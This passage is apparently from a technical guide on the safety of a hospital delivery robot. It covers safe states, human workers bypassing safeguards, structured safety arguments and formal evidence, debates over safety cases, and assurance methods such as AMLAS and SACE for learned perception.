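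Buyers may have to ask for side protection. OMRON's *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual* describes a safety-rated laser as part of the robot and side lasers as optional. Milo's developers added their filter partly because the planner couldn't detect obstacles in the camera's blind spots along the robot's sides.

### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is a good safe state for the delivery robot in most places, but it would be a bad one for MammoBot, whose arms relax instead so they don't trap the patient. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone that retraces its path and lands after a failure such as losing its signal.

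The problem is especially clear in humanoids, which fall when they lose power. The conventional emergency stop that Ding and colleagues use for comparison cuts power through two switches, which together have a dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. A humanoid's safe state is standing upright, which requires working motors, sensors and balance software for as long as the stop lasts. Nobody has established a failure rate for that combination. Stopping too abruptly can also topple the robot, and a robot that receives the command mid-step has to put its foot down first.

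This makes the stopping time harder to predict. Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 s from detection to standstill, of which the robot's own movement takes up to 1.0 s. That total seems too low, because it matches a wireless delay of 39 ms, the longest they report, while the watchdog allows up to 192 ms. A delay of 192 ms would raise the total to 1.27 s, close to the 1.3 s in their test of lost communication. A person walking at 1.6 m/s would get about 0.25 m closer to the robot in the extra time.

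Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a runtime monitor to predict whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current position. If it could not, the robot should stop before the situation gets worse. At its most cautious setting in simulation, the monitor recognised 99.4% of unsafe states but raised false alarms in 38% of safe ones. On five new runs of the physical robot, it recognised 94.1% of unsafe states and raised false alarms in 30% of safe ones.

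I don't think accuracy above 99% satisfies the risk reduction required for SIL 2, although Sun and colleagues conclude that it does. The figure comes from simulation of one task and measures only the monitor. A SIL applies to the whole safety function, including the controller that stops the robot, and it also sets requirements for how the software is developed.

To choose a safe state, designers can ask for each stage of the job what could hurt someone if the robot stopped there, and what would have to keep working to prevent it:

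| Robot and situation | Safe state | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|
| MammoBot supporting a patient | Relaxed, low-force posture | Motors and force control |
| Humanoid walking | Standing on both feet | Power, sensors and balance software |
| Drone in a mine | Landed after retracing its path | Flight control and navigation without GPS |
| Delivery robot blocking an emergency team | Standstill, then pushed aside by staff | Manual brake release |

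Everything in the last column becomes part of the safety function. A simple standstill is therefore preferable wherever it works, because brakes held by springs need neither power nor software. If a safe state depends on software that might fail, people also need physical protection. For a humanoid, this could be a barrier that keeps people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random points and comparing its behaviour with an approved plan. Such a test would eventually stop the delivery robot halfway into a lift. The manufacturer would then have to decide whether the robot should wait in the doorway or move clear at low speed with its scanner still active.

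### When frequent stops tempt staff to bypass protection

A safety system that stops the robot too often may protect nobody, because staff find a way around it. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* supports this concern with an industry survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that workers bypass safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on the rest. The most common occasion for bypassing, named by 63.3% of respondents, was finding and clearing faults.

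These estimates come from people who chose to answer, and they mostly describe factory machines. Workers may also bypass scanners less often than the average safety device. Only 14.9% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently bypass devices such as light barriers, compared with 45.4% for movable guards, which get in the way more. But if a shiny floor makes a scanner stop the robot thirty times a shift, workers have more reason to bypass it than they would a light barrier on a press.

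In hospitals, staff may give up on the robot. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of hospital robots, cites staff who found the robots so unreliable that they did the jobs themselves. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* describes a delivery robot that staff on an acute ward hardly tolerated because it interrupted their work. Abandoning a robot is safer than disabling its scanner, but the hospital still doesn't get the work it paid for.

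People can defeat an obstacle sensor's protection without touching the sensor, as a death at a water bottling plant in Washington State shows. Strips of torn plastic wrap often triggered the sensors on the plant's driverless forklifts. According to WA FACE's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), investigators believe a worker reached under the raised forks to remove a strip without first pressing the emergency stop. He was outside the sensor's field, so once the strip was gone, the forklift restarted automatically, and the forks came down and crushed him.

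The manual required an emergency stop, and signs warned people not to stand under the forks. Neither did much to protect workers who had to clear the same alarm again and again. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) argues for removing the incentive to bypass safeguards, which people often do when a machine offers no safe way to set it up or clear a fault. The delivery robot's manufacturer could provide a button that holds the brakes on while somebody removes an obstruction.

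It could also let the robot restart automatically only after short stops. A passer-by clears the field within a few seconds, but a longer stop may mean that somebody is kneeling beside the robot to free a wheel. Requiring a button press after every stop would be safer in principle, but nurses would have to press the button so often that they would soon stop checking around the robot first.

Slowing down earlier would prevent many stops. The slowdown can remain in the navigation software unless the manufacturer also relies on it to protect people walking towards the robot.

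Managers also influence whether safeguards are bypassed. In the DGUV survey, companies that tolerated bypassing had defeated safeguards on 33% of their machines, compared with 22.9% at other companies. The same respondents reported both the tolerance and the bypassing, so the link may be weaker than it looks. Still, a ward manager who complains about late deliveries but never asks why the field is now 0.6 m is fairly clearly encouraging the technician to keep it that way.

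## Writing the safety argument

The delivery robot's manufacturer now has a list of hazardous failure modes, test reports and a safety controller that works without the navigation software. An assessor given all this would still have to work out which tests relate to which failure modes. In the safety argument, the manufacturer writes down these connections so that others can check them.

### From a failure mode to a claim

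An argument pattern is a safety argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Weaver's patterns for software come from a 2003 doctoral thesis at the University of York, and the Safety Critical Systems Club lists them in its catalogue. An engineer uses the main ones in this order:

1. Name a hazardous software failure mode, such as "braking command comes too late".
2. Classify it as omission, commission, early, late or wrong value.
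3. Decide whether to argue that the failure mode is absent from the component, that something else handles it, or both.
4. Fill in the pattern for that type and approach.

Weaver and colleagues work through the argument that a component's output will not be late. The component's program must finish in time, the components that supply its inputs must not be late, and the scheduler must start the program on time. The program also needs enough memory and other resources. For the delivery robot, the engineer's argument would therefore have to cover the scanner as well as the safety controller, because a late detection makes the braking command late however fast the controller is.

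Their paper allows a third approach, which is to argue that the failure mode is improbable enough. The pattern in the Club's catalogue only allows the argument that the failure mode is absent or handled. This pattern suits software better because hardly anyone has a credible failure rate for software, but the hardware in the same safety function still needs one.

The claims at the bottom of the argument need evidence. Direct evidence, such as a timing analysis, shows that the software meets the claim. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound, for example that the engineers analysed the version they delivered. Weaver and colleagues expect both for nearly every such claim. If together they are too weak, a record of safe service in existing systems can reinforce them.

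Evidence is also judged by how much of the claim it covers. Suppose the scanner takes 0.12 s of the robot's 0.2 s reaction time and the controller takes the other 0.08 s. Even a perfect timing analysis of the controller covers only 0.08 s of the reaction time. Two pieces of evidence that each cover half of a claim may not cover all of it, because they may both cover the same half.

Pieces of evidence should also be independent of each other. If the testers time the stop with the controller's own clock and that clock runs slow, the measured time will be too short, and a watchdog that shared the clock would miss the delay too. A timing analysis that assumes the correct clock speed will match the testers' measurement. Filming the test with a separate camera would expose the mistake.

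### Repeating the argument at each level of design

In *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins and Kelly call Weaver's patterns too narrow because they concentrate on reducing known failure modes. They also object that the patterns address tracing of safety requirements at only one point, although developers reinterpret those requirements at every stage of design. Finally, they consider the structure too rigid for new technologies.

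The first criticism is the most important for robots. Until the manufacturer added the 0.6 m doorway field, the delivery robot had no field-selection software, so "field too short for the speed" could not be one of its failure modes. An engineer who kept filling in patterns for the old list of failure modes would produce an argument that looked complete but omitted the new danger.

In Hawkins and Kelly's patterns, engineers repeat the argument at each level of design, from the software requirements through the architecture to the code. At every level they have to support the same four claims:

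- The software meets its safety requirements.
- Those requirements suit the design at this level and follow from the level above.
- The designers have not introduced hazardous mistakes at this level.
- The engineers have looked for new hazardous behaviour at this level and written requirements to deal with it.

At the requirements level, the delivery robot must brake in time for a person in the field. At the architecture level, the designers add a component that switches between the two fields. To support the fourth claim, they must consider what happens if it switches at the wrong moment, so they add a requirement that the speed fall to 1.0 m/s before the switch. At the code level, the speed might be stored as a whole number of metres per second. A program that drops the decimals turns 1.2 into 1 and selects the short field too soon, so the code needs its own requirement.

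Engineers don't have to supply every claim at every level. They can replace the search for new hazardous behaviour with a stated assumption that somebody has done it, but Hawkins and Kelly warn that this greatly weakens the argument. A reviewer should check the assumptions first, because stating an assumption is the easiest way to fill a gap.

### Two case studies

In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues tried the patterns on two real systems. One was Wildcat, a prototype driverless all-terrain vehicle from BAE Systems that follows a route by satellite navigation. The researchers looked at what happens when it loses the satellite signal.

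The existing safety requirement was that the vehicle keep to its last good path until the signal returned. This did not fit the pattern because it described a remedy without naming what the software might do wrong. It was rewritten as a contribution to a hazard: the software fails to plan a safe path when the signal is lost or blocked.

They then split the requirement in two. If the vehicle loses the signal briefly, it navigates by its motion sensors, and after 30 seconds without a signal it halts. Each decision created a new problem. Position estimates from motion sensors drift, so the vehicle could hit an object it had planned to avoid. A vehicle that halts in a tunnel may be stranded there. This shows why engineers need to look for hazards again after each design decision.

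The second system was aircraft electronics with a structure much like the delivery robot's. A controller performs the system's functions but must pass all critical outputs through a safety monitor, which blocks any that would violate a listed safety property. The patterns call for direct evidence at each level that the monitor enforces those properties. There was none for individual software classes. The developers planned to test each class against its design specification, but nobody had shown that the specification captured the safety properties. The developers had also looked for new failure modes only at the architecture level.

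They said they spent much of their effort on general quality work rather than on specific ways the software could contribute to a hazard. This may be the most useful finding, since a team can use it to decide where to spend its time.

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the patterns are flexible and fairly easy to use. Their evidence for ease of use is mainly that researchers new to the patterns managed to apply them to Wildcat, but those researchers built only a partial argument about one aspect of one hazard. Hawkins and colleagues also concede that users need clearer guidance. Nobody wrote a second argument without the patterns for comparison, so the gaps might have come to light anyway. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) surveyed two decades of work on safety patterns and found a lack of research on how such patterns improve safety claims.

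### The delivery robot's argument

The hazard in this example is "robot strikes a person". Strictly, this is a hazardous event, but safety cases often call it a hazard. The manufacturer has identified four ways the software can contribute: it can fail to stop the robot, begin the stop more than 0.43 s after detection, use a field too short for the robot's speed, or move the robot while someone is loading it.

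```
GOAL G1
Software contributions to "robot strikes a person"
are acceptably managed.
 |
 |-- CONTEXT C1: 80 kg robot, up to 1.2 m/s, dry level
 |   floor; people standing still or loading the robot.
 |
 |-- ASSUMPTION A1: the team has identified all hazards
 |   of the robot as a whole.
 |
 |-- STRATEGY S1: argue over each identified contribution.
      |
      |-- RESTS ON
      |   GOAL G2: the team has found ALL contributions.
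      |
      |-- GOAL G3: "no stop" is acceptably managed.
      |-- GOAL G4: "stop later than 0.43 s" is acceptably
      |            managed.
      |-- GOAL G5: "field too short for the speed" is
      |            acceptably managed.
      |-- GOAL G6: "movement during loading" is acceptably
                   managed.
```

The scanner can't protect a nurse who is loading medicines, because the nurse usually stands beside the robot and the field lies ahead of it. The manufacturer therefore fits a switch that makes the safety controller hold the brakes on while the lid is open. The evidence for the four contributions might be:

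| Goal | Failure mode | Approach | Direct evidence | Backing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G3 | Omission | Handled: brakes engage if the scanner or controller goes silent | Tests that cut the scanner's signal and halt the controller's program, with a dummy ahead | Tested software is the delivered version |
| G4 | Late | Absent; also handled by a watchdog with its own clock | Worst-case timing analysis; stops filmed by a separate camera | Analysis used the delivered processor and program |
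| G5 | Early selection of the 0.6 m field | Absent; a second speed measurement handles false readings | Check of every path through the selection logic; tests with a false speed | Review comparing the checked logic with the code |
| G6 | Commission | Handled: open lid keeps the brakes on | Drive commands sent with the lid open | Observation of how staff load the robot |

G3 also needs the calculated hardware failure rate. The evidence for G6 may well be the weak point, though it can look like a formality. If nurses sometimes put a parcel on top of the closed lid, the switch does not protect them.

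Each piece of evidence should be specific. Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, observe that safety case writers often cite a large set of documents, such as a whole fault tree analysis, and leave the reader to find the relevant part. In their pattern, an engineer traces a single failure mode or unsafe control action to the requirement that addresses it, then to the design change and the test of that change. They taught an early version to 18 students, and four of the six groups could use it directly. For G5, the manufacturer would cite the worksheet row about choosing the short field too early rather than the whole 140-page hazard analysis.

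The rest of the argument depends on G2, the claim that engineers have, in Hawkins and Kelly's words, "completely and correctly identified" the software's contributions. If there is a fifth contribution, the argument has no branch for it, and G3 to G6 can all be true while the robot runs somebody over. The evidence for G2 would be the STPA, the SHARD worksheets, the survey of the wards and a second analyst's attempt at part of the work.

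That evidence can show that competent people searched hard, but not that they found everything. In this case, it shows that they missed something. The manufacturer's own list of hazardous failure modes includes a wrong turning command while reversing, which can back the robot into someone it can't detect. None of the four contributions covers this, so G2 is false as it stands. The manufacturer has to add a branch to the argument or stop the robot from reversing near people.

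Context C1 has another problem because it leaves out visitors who walk towards the robot. Narrowing a claim is legitimate, and *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends limiting safety claims for robots in the nuclear industry to specific parts of the system. But the hospital needs an argument that covers these visitors too. The manufacturer can extend C1 to people approaching at up to 1.6 m/s by lengthening the field to 2.32 m, but it must then tighten the 0.43 s limit in G4.

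*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) suggests keeping the argument about risk separate from the reasons for trusting that argument. The main diagram should contain only what directly helps cause or prevent the hazard. The analysts' qualifications and the reliability of the test tools go into separate confidence arguments, linked to the points they support. Without this separation, writers tend to add material "just in case", and readers lose track of why the robot is supposed to be safe.

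He also separates claims about operation. The manufacturer can claim that the robot left the factory with a 1.0 m field, but only the hospital can ensure that the technician doesn't shorten it. If the safety case marks this as the hospital's responsibility, a ward manager can find it without reading about processor timing.

### Formal evidence from software models

Whenever the manufacturer changes the field-selection software, somebody has to notice whether the old evidence for G5 is still valid. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate much of the updating for software modelled in RoboChart, a notation for drawing a robot's control software as state machines.

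An engineer writes a requirement by filling in a sentence template, such as "When *this event* occurs, *that event* shall also be seen". The software turns the sentence into a formal assertion. One of three existing tools then checks the assertion against the model. FDR and PRISM explore the model's possible behaviour, and Isabelle helps construct a proof. The software then replaces the old result in the assurance case with the new one, even if the check failed, so a claim that no longer holds doesn't keep its old evidence.

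Yan and colleagues tried this on four robots:

| Robot | Assertions | States / transitions in the model | Time for the automated conversion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | 3 | 8 / 11 | 0.10 s |
| Painting robot | 4 | 7 / 10 | 0.36 s |
| Underwater vehicle | 1 | 5 / 18 | 0.67 s |
| Maintenance robot | 4 | 25 / 35 | 0.18 s |

The times exclude the checking itself, which can take much longer. For one requirement of the mail robot, PRISM explored about 644,000 states for each of eight offices and took about five and a half minutes in total.

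The times also exclude the manual work of filling in the sentence, which takes 5 to 10 minutes per requirement. This saves the engineer from writing the assertion by hand, which takes 3 to 10 minutes, and updating the assurance case, which takes another minute or two. On these figures, the engineer saves little or no time at first. The benefit comes when the model changes, because the engineer can rerun every check without rewriting the requirements.

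The mail robot is the closest to the delivery robot, and it shows how weak a formally verified claim can be. The top requirement is that the robot delivers the mail, and the main threat is a flat battery. The battery holds 20 units, each move uses one, and the charging station restores four at a time. PRISM confirmed one supporting requirement, that the probability of running out of power is below 0.5 at each of the eight offices. But a robot that was certain to run out at one of the offices, with an equal chance at each, would also meet this requirement, because the probability at each office would be only 0.125. Another requirement is that there is some path on which the robot doesn't get stuck, which would hold even if the robot got stuck on every other path.

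The painting robot has a more serious safety requirement. It charges paint with high voltage, which can cause a fire, so the software must set the voltage to zero when the 24-volt supply fails. The published assertion checks that the model produces only sequences of events that the requirement allows, which rules out certain other events before the voltage is set to zero. But a controller that froze as soon as the supply failed would also pass, because it would produce no forbidden event, so the check doesn't exclude an omission. A separate check that the controller can't freeze would help, and the same tool can generate one.

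Both problems can occur even when the tools work correctly. A reviewer who sees "formally verified" should read the exact assertion and consider what dangerous things a robot could do without violating it. The reviewer also needs evidence that the model matches the code, as with the stop function that Benjumea and colleagues verified.

For the delivery robot, the field-selection logic would be a good candidate for model checking. It is small and has a precise requirement: the 0.6 m field must never be active while the measured speed exceeds 1.0 m/s. A model checker could go through every sequence of doorways, stops and restarts, which no test team could do. The result would depend on the measured speed being correct, so the robot would still need the second speed measurement.

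### Drafting arguments with language models

A language model can produce a complete GSN argument in seconds from a pattern and a hazard list. Researchers have tried this on large systems, including self-driving software in Odu, Belle and Wang's *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*. Others want language models to review the arguments too, as in *LLMs as Judges* (2025).

There is still little evidence that the drafts are good enough. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for scientific support for these uses and concluded that much remained to be demonstrated before language models could be considered fit for either. Today's models are far more capable than those of May 2025, so this view of the technology may be out of date. But a trial is still needed to compare the models' arguments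 with known faults in a system.

Fluent writing makes such trials more important. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) presents a dataset of arguments written by people and by language models, and notes that the two could be difficult to tell apart, for instance when there are very many safety requirements. In the delivery robot's case, a model could easily write "the team has found all contributions", cite the hazard analysis and format everything correctly. The reversing problem would remain, and the tidy diagram might make a reviewer less likely to look for it.

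Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes between people producing a good assurance case because they struggled with it and producing one despite the struggle. Automating the writing removes only drudgery in the second case, but in the first it may remove the work that made the engineers understand their robot.

Some of the work in a safety case is drudgery, such as renumbering goals and finding claims without evidence, and a language model can already do it under supervision. Other work takes careful thought, such as working out whether a nurse might load the robot without opening the lid. A simple way to check that the team understands the argument is to ask an engineer to defend a branch of it without the document. If nobody on the team can explain why the limit is 0.43 s, the team doesn't understand that part of the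 argument, and it matters little whether a person or a model wrote it.

### The dispute over safety cases

All the branches of the delivery robot's argument support the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. Nancy Leveson thinks arguing toward that conclusion is the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses "safety case" narrowly to mean an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to write one tend to collect evidence for the conclusion and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Hawkins lists two related objections from her papers: companies often write the safety case after finishing the design, too late to influence it, and they treat it as a paperwork exercise.

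Hobbs (2015) agrees with her in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying researchers have shown that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports other critics' complaints, including that authors get too little guidance and that safety cases need a strong regulator to be useful.

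Both sides cite the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review. According to MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and described a "culture of paper safety". Hawkins quotes other passages, in which Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" but also found that a properly prepared one would have prevented the loss.

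These readings are compatible. A careless safety case did harm because people relied on it, and a careful one would probably have found the danger. The important question is then how often companies write careless ones. Hawkins, who has spent years developing the method, concedes a lot to Leveson by saying that ineffective safety cases greatly outnumber good ones.

The accident statistics don't show much about whether safety cases work. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that she gave no source and that published North Sea data don't support her claim. He is right to ask for a source, but the data he points to start in the late 1990s, several years after Britain introduced offshore safety cases, so they can't show whether safety cases made a difference. He also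 cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. Wilkinson helped develop the British system and was the main designer of Australia's offshore regulator, so he isn't neutral, but he knows better than most how these systems work in practice.

His answer to confirmation bias is a regulator who challenges the safety case rigorously. Leveson doubts that this is enough. In *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, Andrew Rae summarises her view that regulators slip into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Peter Ladkin responded by asking why, if so, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from the same bias "in spades". A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another discussion on the list, reports that companies present the same case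 for the same equipment under both systems and that assessors approach it the same way.

This is a fair point against blaming the format. If an aircraft assessor and a safety case assessor read the same evidence in the same way, any bias probably affects both. But their agreement doesn't show that either is unbiased, because people are poor at noticing a bias they share with their colleagues.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept confirmation bias as a credible risk, but they reject some objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development. They also point out that people could ask whether any safety activity works and is worth the cost. Nobody knows how many injuries the delivery robot's hazard analysis will prevent either, and that is no reason to skip it.

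The more constructive replies change how people write the argument. In Hawkins's method, the author looks for reasons each level of claims might be false before writing the next. An independent reviewer examines the result, and the author revises it when the robot or its use changes. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further and recommends recording the search for such reasons, called defeaters, in the case. It also describes a countercase, an argument for the opposite of the top claim.

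These remedies are plausible, but there is little evidence that they work. Hawkins demonstrates his method on a simplified insulin pump, without comparing it with ordinary practice. A countercase for the delivery robot, arguing that it will strike a person, would at least take only a few days to try. It would probably begin with the visitor looking at a phone, whom the main argument excludes in half a line of context. The manufacturer should give the job to an engineer whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date.

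## Covering learned perception and control

Protecting the visitor who walks towards the delivery robot while looking at a phone requires either a longer scanner field or a slower robot. Suppose the manufacturer wants to keep the current field and normal speed, so it adds a camera with a learned person detector, a program trained on labelled pictures. The robot still drives at 1.2 m/s, but slows to 0.48 m/s when it detects somebody approaching. At that speed, the 1.0 m field is long enough even for a person walking at 1.6 m/s.

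One afternoon, low sun shines through the window at the end of the corridor, and the detector misses a visitor in a pale coat. The developers replay the recording and find no fault in the camera, the code or the arithmetic, but the trained model gave the wrong output for those images.

### A failure without a bug

In the computing definitions, a fault is the cause of an error, but here the error has several possible causes. The training pictures may have included too few people against bright windows, or the labellers may have skipped silhouettes. The camera may handle strong contrast badly. Perhaps nobody wrote a requirement about low sun. All of these could be true at once.

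With ordinary code, developers can usually point to the lines they changed and call those the fault. Developers often repair a learned detector by retraining it, which can change millions of numbers at once. Retraining may fix the detector's failure to see the pale coat but make it miss wheelchair users it used to detect, so the team has to repeat all its tests, not just the one for low sun.

None of the ROBUST fault classes fits learned perception and control well. Even the "models" class covers things such as robot dimensions and units. The manufacturer could add a class for learned behaviour, with separate labels for training data, labelling, sensor limits and use outside the intended conditions. Coders should be free to choose "unknown", and they should look for ordinary bugs first. For example, if the code swaps the red and blue values in each image before passing it to the model, the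 detector may get much worse without crashing, and changing one line will fix it.

The failure is still systematic, because a fixed model normally makes the same mistake on the same picture. But the developers don't know exactly which conditions trigger it, and "low sun and a pale coat" is a guess from one recording.

### Failure modes of a detector

Failure modes carry over more easily than fault classes because they describe the output, whatever the cause. To judge their effects, the team first has to work out when the robot must start slowing down. Slowing from 1.2 to 0.48 m/s at 1.5 m/s² takes 0.48 s. In that time the robot covers 0.40 m and the visitor 0.77 m, and the visitor must still be 1.0 m away at the end:

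0.40 + 0.77 + 1.0 = 2.17 m

The robot must therefore start slowing when the visitor is about 2.2 m away. Until then, the two approach each other at 2.8 m/s. If the camera takes ten frames a second, the gap shrinks by 0.28 m per frame.

| Detector's failure | Failure mode | Effect on the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: no report of a visitor who is there | Omission | Robot stays at 1.2 m/s |
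| False: a coat on a hook reported as a person | Commission | Robot slows for nothing |
| Misplaced: visitor reported 0.5 m too far away | Wrong value | Robot is still moving at about 0.8 m/s when the visitor enters the scanner's field |
| Misclassified: wheelchair user reported as a trolley | Wrong value | Robot stays at 1.2 m/s |
| Late: correct report arrives three frames late | Late | Visitor is 0.84 m closer when the robot starts slowing |
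| Unstable: reports come and go | Series of omissions | Software can't work out that the visitor is approaching |

Unstable output can be dangerous even when average performance looks tolerable. If the software needs three detections in a row to estimate a person's walking speed, a detector that misses every third frame will never let it make that estimate, even though it finds the person in 67% of frames.

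*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adapts the HAZOP guide words for perception. "Less" means fewer objects than are present, "part of" means the component detects only part of an object, and "as well as" might mean it marks an extra area as safe to drive on. The guidance also suggests adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The last is useful because a plausible mistake will pass most checks. For example, a report that places a visitor half a metre too far away is harder to reject than one that places the visitor 20 m behind a wall.

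### Five chances to detect one person

Suppose tests show that the detector misses a person in 1 of every 1,000 frames in which somebody is present. It gets five frames while the visitor walks from about 3.6 m away to 2.2 m, and one detection is enough to slow the robot. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the visitor in all five frames is:

(1/1,000)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵

If each robot meets 20 approaching people an hour, a fleet of 100 robots, each driving 2,000 hours a year, has 4 million such encounters a year. At this rate the fleet would completely miss one person about every 250 million years.

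But low sun doesn't come and go between frames. If whatever hides the visitor in one frame also hides them in the next four, the chance of missing them in all five is still 1 in 1,000, and the fleet misses 4,000 people a year. The measured rate of 1 miss per 1,000 frames is the same in both cases.

Most detectors will be somewhere in between:

| Share of misses whose cause lasts for all five frames | Chance of missing a person in all five | People missed per year |
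|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000000004 |
| 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 40 |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 400 |
| All | 10⁻³ | 4,000 |

Even if only a small share of missed detections have a lasting cause, such as glare, they account for nearly all the people the robot misses. A faster camera won't help much, because it would take 50 pictures of the same visitor in the same glare.

Most people the detector misses will step aside, and the scanner still triggers a stop. But if a visitor never looks up, the robot would hit them while still moving at 0.95 m/s.

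Testers can't use shuffled single pictures to estimate what share of missed detections have lasting causes, so they need recordings of whole encounters. They should count the people the detector has not found by the time each person is 2.2 m away. The sample size is the number of different people, so ten thousand frames of the same 50 volunteers give a sample of 50.

Adding a different type of sensor is more useful than adding extra frames. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose object detector may miss translucent walls, and the remedy is to add another kind of sensor. This works only if the same cause doesn't affect both sensors, so the team should test them together. Strong sunlight, for instance, can interfere with both cameras and some laser sensors.

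### Safety of the intended functionality

Carmakers faced this problem early, because a driver-assistance system can cause a crash without a broken part or a coding mistake. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies" in specification or performance.

The delivery robot has both kinds of insufficiency. Its 1.0 m field is an insufficient specification because it protects only people standing still, and this problem does not involve AI. The detector's miss in low sun is insufficient performance.

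Under ISO 21448, engineers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, improve the design or restrict its use, and then test known dangerous scenarios and assess the chance of meeting unknown ones. The standard covers foreseeable misuse. It excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults covered by the car standard ISO 26262, so a carmaker needs other standards for those.

The standard applies only to road vehicles. A robot manufacturer can borrow its method but can't use it to show compliance with machinery law. ISO published the standard in June 2022 and now lists it as due for revision.

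### AMLAS for the learned component

The most detailed method for arguing that a learned component is safe enough probably comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the first version in February 2021. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain it with an invented detector of stop signs for a driverless car. Each of the six stages has its own argument pattern:

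1. Scope. Engineers work out what the car needs from the detector. It must find stop signs within 80 m in 95% of frames, report signs that don't exist in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 m of their true position.
2. Requirements. They translate these needs into something developers can measure, here a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. The detector must achieve this across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to the sign.
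3. Data. The pictures must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example they come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that don't exist on British roads. It also adds artificial pictures of heavy rain.
4. Learning. Developers record why they chose the model and training method, then select the candidate with the best balance between missed and false signs.
5. Verification. Using data that the developers have not seen, testers look for difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.
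6. Deployment. The team repeats the tests on the car's own computer, because a compressed version of the model may be less accurate. It also plans how to monitor the detector in use.

A safety claim can most easily lose its meaning at the requirements stage. Mean average precision combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well it locates the signs. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs with no false reports, but never finds the other 10%, can score 0.90. It then meets the translated requirement while missing twice as many signs as the original one allows. Paterson and colleagues say the team has to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements, which this threshold does not.

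If the 95% in the original requirement is an average over all frames, a detector could meet it by finding the same 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never finding the twentieth. The requirement should therefore apply to each sign separately. At 30 frames a second, the 1% limit on false reports allows a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the car must not brake because of a single frame.

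Researchers have applied AMLAS to a pedestrian braking system, a wildfire alert system and software that recommends sepsis treatment. It has also been useful after deployment. Users found a hazard that the original analysis of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer had missed. The system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. In the terms used for the delivery robot, the marked extent was a wrong value.

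According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies*, regulators and government recommend AMLAS and SACE. The centre, based at York, is promoting its own methods, but independent researchers have also used AMLAS. Their studies show that people can apply it, but not that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues list precise safety metrics and how to justify data requirements among the open questions. AMLAS is designed mainly for supervised learning, where developers train a model on labelled examples, and large language models are not the main concern of their paper.

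### SACE for the whole robot

A robot with a good detector can still be unsafe. SACE covers the whole autonomous system in eight stages: its operating context, hazardous scenarios, safe operating concept, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the intended conditions, and verification. York first issued it in July 2022. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly changes the verification stage. Both AMLAS and SACE are voluntary guidance for manufacturers.

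For the delivery robot, the stage that covers operation outside the intended conditions matters most. If the manufacturer tested the detector only in ordinary indoor light, the robot needs a way to recognise when the light is different. It may have to use an indirect measurement, like the car in SACE that uses its automatic windscreen wiper setting to judge whether the rain is too heavy for autonomous driving.

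The delivery robot could use a light sensor to detect strong glare and slow to 0.48 m/s. As it passes a row of windows, the reading may keep crossing the limit, making the robot speed up and slow down every few seconds. SACE's remedy is to treat the robot as outside its intended conditions for a minimum period. The manufacturer might require ten seconds without glare before the robot speeds up again.

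This protects only against conditions that somebody thought to measure. A light sensor, for example, won't detect that a visitor's coat is the same colour as the wall. SACE also doesn't define how safe is safe enough, which the manufacturer has to decide beforehand. All of SACE's activities take place before the robot enters service.

### ISO/IEC work on AI in safety functions

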